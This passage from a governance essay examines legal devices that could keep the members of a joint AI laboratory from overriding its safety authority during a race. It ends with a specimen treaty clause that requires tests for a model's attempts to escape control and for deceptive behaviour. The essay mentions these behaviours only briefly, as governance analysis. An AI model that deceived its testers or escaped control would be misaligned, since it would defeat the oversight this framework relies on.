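McCallum's objection to central bank independence applies to all the usual safeguards, because members who can repeal the rule can also repeal the safeguard that protects it. A safeguard therefore works best if it depends on someone other than the member governments, or if removing it takes longer than obeying it.

**Waiting periods** guard against decisions made in a panic or on bad intelligence. A state leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice and explain the "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests. For a laboratory, the value of a waiting period depends on how long the safety authority would otherwise block a run. If the authority holds up a run for 90 days and an override takes 60, the members save only 30 days by overriding. If the authority refuses outright, the members can still override it after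 60 days, so the wait only postpones the run. A determined government may also get around a waiting period. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, suspended it one day before it took effect, and announced in January 2003 that it needed only one more day of notice.

**Ratification by national parliaments** helps when the governments agree but their countries do not. Under Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union, leaders who want to move a policy from unanimous to majority voting must notify every national parliament, and any one of them can stop the change by objecting within six months. This protection is weakest where the government controls its parliament, and it assumes that members of parliament are allowed to know what they are voting on. Ratification can also be slow. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in June 1992, and it came into force ten months late, after Denmark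 had won exemptions and voted again.

Publishing refusals makes it harder to hide a warning. The American law of 1957 made the reactor committee's reports public except where "security classification prevents" disclosure. A joint laboratory could classify almost everything, so its treaty should require it to publish at least the date of each refusal and the rule involved. Publishing refusals will not expose an authority that gives in to members' wishes before anyone asks. To expose that, the laboratory would have to publish the technical reviewers' recommendations alongside the authority's decisions.

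**Signed override decisions** deal with pressure that leaves no record, such as a tense phone call. If Canada's finance minister disagrees with the Bank of Canada about monetary policy, section 14 of the Bank of Canada Act allows the minister to issue a written directive, in specific terms and for a specified period, after consulting the governor and getting the cabinet's approval. The government must publish the directive at once and lay it before Parliament within fifteen days. Canada adopted this rule in 1967, after a public fight in which the government had tried to remove a governor. No minister has yet issued a directive, which may mean that the bank is independent or that it is accommodating. In either case, the minister cannot present an order as the bank's own decision.

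**Automatic expiry** keeps a temporary relaxation from outlasting its cause. In the five-member example, the members wrote a limit of 5 percent into the rules during the race, and afterwards any one of them could veto the return to 1 percent. If the new limit lapses after 90 days unless renewed, the most cautious member can veto the renewal instead. But whoever wanted the relaxation must not be the one who renews it. Under the US National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than 45 years.

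**Liability** addresses the problem at Lagoona Beach, where most of the danger fell on people with no say in the decision. The 1972 convention on damage from space objects makes a launching state pay for harm on the ground whether or not it was careless, and states that launch together are each liable for the whole amount. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. If an AI accident would cost $100 billion, members who raise the risk from 1 to 5 percent add $4 billion to their expected bill, which finance ministries would notice. But a government that expects to lose its security if it loses the race may not care about the bill, and no government could pay for the worst accidents.

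**An independent finding on the rival** is the remedy when members supply the evidence for their own request. American trade law requires something similar. Under section 201 of the Trade Act of 1974, the president can restrict imports to protect an industry only after the International Trade Commission finds that imports are a substantial cause of serious injury to it. The commission has up to six members, who serve nine-year terms, and no more than three can come from one party. In 1980 Ford and the car workers' union asked for protection from Japanese cars. The commission voted three to two that imports were not the main cause of the industry's trouble, which closed that legal route. The government still got a restriction the following spring, when Japan agreed under American pressure to limit its exports "voluntarily".

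Of the seven, parliamentary ratification and the independent finding do the most to involve people the members do not control. The others mostly impose burdens on the members, and they work only while the members leave them in place.

### Ackerman's rising supermajorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a more elaborate limit on emergency powers after a terrorist attack. The legislature could approve the powers by simple majority at first, but would need 60 percent to continue them after about two months, then 70 percent, then 80 percent for every later renewal. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, in which the first extension of a state of emergency needs a majority and later ones need 60 percent.

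Ackerman's escalator relies on fear fading unevenly. Some people who go along in the first month will start to object by the fourth, when a small minority is enough to end the emergency. In a laboratory with five members, however, 70 and 80 percent both mean four votes, so one dissenter could never stop a renewal, and two could do so only from the third stage. While all five members fear the rival, their unanimous vote meets any threshold. The escalator is a good way to end an emergency that some people have stopped believing in, but it doesn't help at the start of a race, or later if the rival keeps gaining.

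### Two American exemption clauses

An exemption clause can relieve pressure on a safety rule, as Lohmann's escape clause does, provided that using it carries some penalty. Two clauses in American environmental law let officials set a rule aside for national security. Nobody used either for decades, until the Trump administration used both within twelve months.

Section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act lets the president exempt an industrial site from a toxic air pollution standard for up to two years, and renew the exemption, if he determines that the technology to meet the standard is not available and that the exemption is in the interests of national security. In March 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to apply by email. *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026) drew on 3,000 pages of those emails and reported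 that more than 180 facilities in 38 states and Puerto Rico had received exemptions. About 250,000 people live within a mile of those facilities.

The first condition should have been difficult to meet, because it is a question of fact about each plant. Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions*, by a lawyer for one of the groups suing over the exemptions, gives reasons to doubt that anyone checked. Some coal plants and medical sterilisers had already reported emissions low enough to comply. The EPA concluded in October 2025 that coke ovens would not face significant immediate difficulty in meeting their new standard. Six weeks later, the president determined that the technology did not exist and exempted the whole coke oven industry. The government's main answer to the five lawsuits is that courts have no power to review his determination. If that is right, a president can satisfy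 both conditions just by declaring that they are met.

The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to make sure their projects do not threaten the survival of a protected species. A committee of senior officials, nicknamed the "God Squad", can grant exemptions. Normally it must find that no reasonable alternative exists and that the project's benefits outweigh those of other options. But under section 7(j), the committee "shall" grant an exemption if the defence secretary finds that the exemption is necessary for national security.

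On 31 March 2026 the committee used section 7(j) for the first time, to exempt oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), the defence secretary argued that lawsuits threatened to halt production, and that a halt would disrupt military operations and benefit Iran and Russia. Concern about rivals was therefore part of the official reason. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* notes that the vote was unanimous, but this shows little about the members' own views because the law required them to vote that way.

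| | Clean Air Act, section 112(i)(4) | Endangered Species Act, section 7(j) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The president | The committee, which must follow the defence secretary's finding |
| Test | Technology not available, and national security interest | Necessary for national security |
| Time limit | Two years, renewable | None in section 7(j); exemptions are normally permanent |
| First used | April 2025 | March 2026 |
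| Scope so far | More than 180 facilities in six industries | Existing Gulf leases and new ones through 2029 |
| Position on court review | The government says there is none | Appeals courts only |

As written, the time limit makes a large difference. Regulators had assumed that a Gulf lease could last 40 years, so drilling under a lease from 2029 might continue into the late 2060s. The air exemptions of July 2025 end two years after the sites' original compliance deadlines, unless the president renews them.

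The Gulf exemption also stopped some of the research into the harm. Regulators had estimated that only 51 Rice's whales were left, and a judge in Louisiana had ordered a federal agency to redo its study of how the industry affects them. He withdrew the order in April because of the exemption (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Drops Order to Redo Whale Study After 'God Squad' Action*, 2026). In June another judge dismissed a challenge to the agency's 2025 analysis as moot (Farah, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis after 'God Squad'*, 2026). A laboratory that exempted a training run from its safety standard could likewise lose the tests that would have shown whether the exemption was a mistake.

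*Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction* (Mike-DefendAnimals, 2026) reports that the exemption did keep the existing measures to avoid or reduce harm to wildlife, and that district courts dismissed three challenges in November. The ruling of 23 November was about which court should hear the case and left open whether the exemption was lawful. By then, almost eight months had passed since the vote, long enough for an AI training run to start and finish.

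Courts can still enforce limits on emergency powers. On 11 September 2026 a federal court ruled that the Energy Department had exceeded its authority by forcing a Michigan coal plant to stay open past its retirement date (PBS News, *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open*, 2026). But the order dated from the previous year, so the plant had run under it for many months by then.

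Above all, a laboratory's exemption clause should assign the finding of fact to someone other than the official who wants the exemption. It should also name a court that can act within days and require safety tests to continue while the exemption lasts.

### A right that belongs to an outsider

Unlike everything discussed so far, Article 37 of the Vienna Convention can stop the members from changing a rule on their own. A treaty can give a right to a state that is not a party, and under Article 36 that state is presumed to accept the right unless it indicates otherwise. If the parties intended the right to be irrevocable when they granted it, Article 37 bars them from revoking or modifying it without that state's consent.

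The members of a laboratory could use this to set a minimum safety standard that they owe to one or more non-members. They could change their rules freely above that minimum, but they would need the consent of a government that is not in the race to go below it.

In the five-member example, the rival's gains had moved the members' ideal limits to 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10 percent, while the authority still wanted 1 percent. Suppose the floor rules out any limit looser than 3 percent. The table gives the limit closest to 1 percent that the authority can get.

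| Votes needed to change the limit | No floor, no override cost | Floor at 3% only | Override cost of 3 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 7% | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 of 5 | 6% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| 5 of 5 | 5% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

In the last column, where a floor is in place, the most the members can gain from an override is a move from 1 to 3 percent, worth 2 units to each of them. The penalty for an override is 3 units, so none of them wants one, whatever the voting rule. Because the floor rules out larger gains, a modest penalty is enough to deter the smaller changes that are still possible.

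Requiring an outside country's consent to loosen the minimum safety standards works only if that country is more cautious than every member. An ally that also fears the rival would probably consent, so including it would add nothing. A better choice is a country that an accident could harm and that gains little if the laboratory wins. Several such countries, each with its own right to refuse, would be safer than one, because the members could pay a single poor country to consent.

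An old dispute over customs posts near Geneva comes close to this case. In 1815 the powers that had defeated Napoleon kept French customs posts away from the city so that it could trade freely with the surrounding countryside. In 1919 the parties to the Treaty of Versailles, including France, declared that this arrangement no longer suited present conditions. France moved its customs posts to the border in 1923, and in 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice ordered it to move them back. The agreement of all the Versailles powers could not take away a right that belonged to Switzerland, which had not signed the treaty.

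The Court found, however, that Switzerland had in effect been a party to the original bargain, so the case is not a pure test of an outsider's right. It also warned against presuming lightly that states mean to create such a right. The International Law Commission debated these rights on 20 May 1966, as its *855th Meeting* (1966) records, but courts have rarely tested the rule that came out of those debates. The laboratory's members should therefore state in the treaty that the right is irrevocable and survives the treaty's end, or sign a separate agreement with each outsider, which would make it a party in the ordinary way.

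They should not give the right to the laboratory itself. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) extends these rules to international organisations, but it is not in force. More importantly, an organisation that the members control would consent to whatever they wanted.

### Secrecy, enforcement and abuse

An outsider can defend a right only if it knows when somebody has violated it, but no government will show its most powerful model to a foreign country. Inspectors whom both sides trust could instead send the outsider a monthly certificate saying that the floor had been met, and a missing certificate would alert it to a possible violation. The members would have to accept that the certificates reveal roughly when the laboratory is training.

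Enforcement is harder. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, so the treaty must provide for that in advance. The Court can act quickly. On 2 March 1999 Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. The Court issued an order the next day, but Arizona executed him that same day. The Court later ruled that such orders are binding, but it cannot enforce them itself. Even so, the members would have to openly break their legal obligations to a specific country, which is harder than agreeing among themselves to change a rule.

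The rival could also hold the right, and it would watch the laboratory more closely than anyone. But it would also have strong reasons to complain about safe training runs, demand inspections to steal secrets, and refuse even sensible changes to the floor. It is better to give a one-sided right to disinterested outsiders. If the rival is given a right, it should accept the same floor for its own program.

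McCallum's objection applies here too, though less strongly, because nobody can make the founders grant an irrevocable right. They are most likely to agree before the race becomes close and when the outsiders offer something in return, such as electricity, chips or a promise not to support the other side.

### Limits that bind the rival too

A minimum safety standard restrains members who want to hurry, and reciprocal limits also give them less reason to hurry. If the rival's program has to pass the same tests, three months of testing does little to weaken the laboratory's position, and the limits its members prefer should move back toward where they were before the rival began gaining.

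In the 1936 London Naval Treaty, Britain, France and the United States agreed to build no battleship above 35,000 tons. Japan had walked out of the negotiations, so the treaty allowed a party to exceed the limits if an outsider's shipbuilding made this necessary, after giving notice and consulting the others. When Japan refused to say what it was building, the three raised the limit to 45,000 tons in June 1938. Japan had already begun the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000. The clause let the three countries raise the limit by an agreed procedure instead of abandoning it, but it could not replace an agreement with Japan.

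Reciprocal limits need inspection on both sides, which is harder for software than for battleships. The laboratory also cannot write these limits alone; its treaty can only offer any outside program the same rights and duties.

### A specimen clause

The following draft combines the more useful devices. Its floor is a set of tests instead of a risk percentage, because an inspector can check whether somebody ran a test, but nobody can yet measure a 3 percent risk.

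1. No member shall start or permit a covered training run, in the laboratory or elsewhere under its control, until inspectors certify that independent testers have examined the preceding model for attempts to escape control, and that staff can stop the run within one hour.
2. The members may override any other refusal by the safety authority through a unanimous decision that each head of government signs. They shall publish the decision and the refusal. It takes effect 14 days later, covers one run, and lapses after 90 days.
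3. If the members rely on a rival's progress, an independent panel must first find, within 21 days, that the override is more likely than not to change which program finishes first.
4. Members are jointly and severally liable for damage from a run under an override. Amendments to paragraphs 2 to 4 require ratification by every member's parliament.
5. Members owe paragraph 1 to each state in the annex. This right is irrevocable without that state's written consent and survives the end of this treaty. The state may bring any breach before the International Court of Justice.
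6. Any other program that accepts paragraph 1 and its inspections acquires the same right.

Suppose the authority delays a run for 90 days because tests for deceptive behaviour gave unclear results. The members' intelligence services report that the rival will deploy its system six months before the laboratory could, and all the members want to override the delay.

The panel's review and the publication period take up to 35 days, so an override saves at most 55 days. The laboratory would then finish about four months behind the rival instead of six. On those facts the panel must refuse the override, because it would not change who finishes first. The members' fear is reasonable, but a lead this large is a poor argument for haste.

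The estimate might be wrong. In the earlier figures, a hurried model has a 10 percent risk of an accident, a fully tested one 4 percent, and the rival's 15 percent. If both programs deploy, the total risk is 23.5 percent with an override and 18.4 percent without. If the override puts the laboratory first and the rival then stops, the risk is only 10 percent. If the panel puts the chance of that at 20 percent, the override carries a risk of 20.8 percent, so waiting is safer. The override and waiting are equally risky when that chance is about 38 percent. The clause requires a chance above 50 percent, so it would sometimes block an override that was slightly safer. At 45 percent, for example, blocking the override would add about one percentage point of risk.

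Suppose the rival's lead is only six weeks. Saving 55 days could put the laboratory first, and the panel might agree that it would. The members can then proceed if the run meets the floor and they satisfy the requirements for signatures, publicity, liability and an end date. But if the unclear tests for deception are also the tests for escape in paragraph 1, the members cannot proceed without the annex states.

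If the panel refused, the members could try to amend paragraph 3, but every parliament would have to ratify the change, which would probably take longer than the 90 days they wanted to avoid. If they started the run in a national data centre instead, paragraph 1 would still apply. No wording can prevent them from starting it in secret and forging the certificate, so somebody on the inside would have to tell the inspectors.
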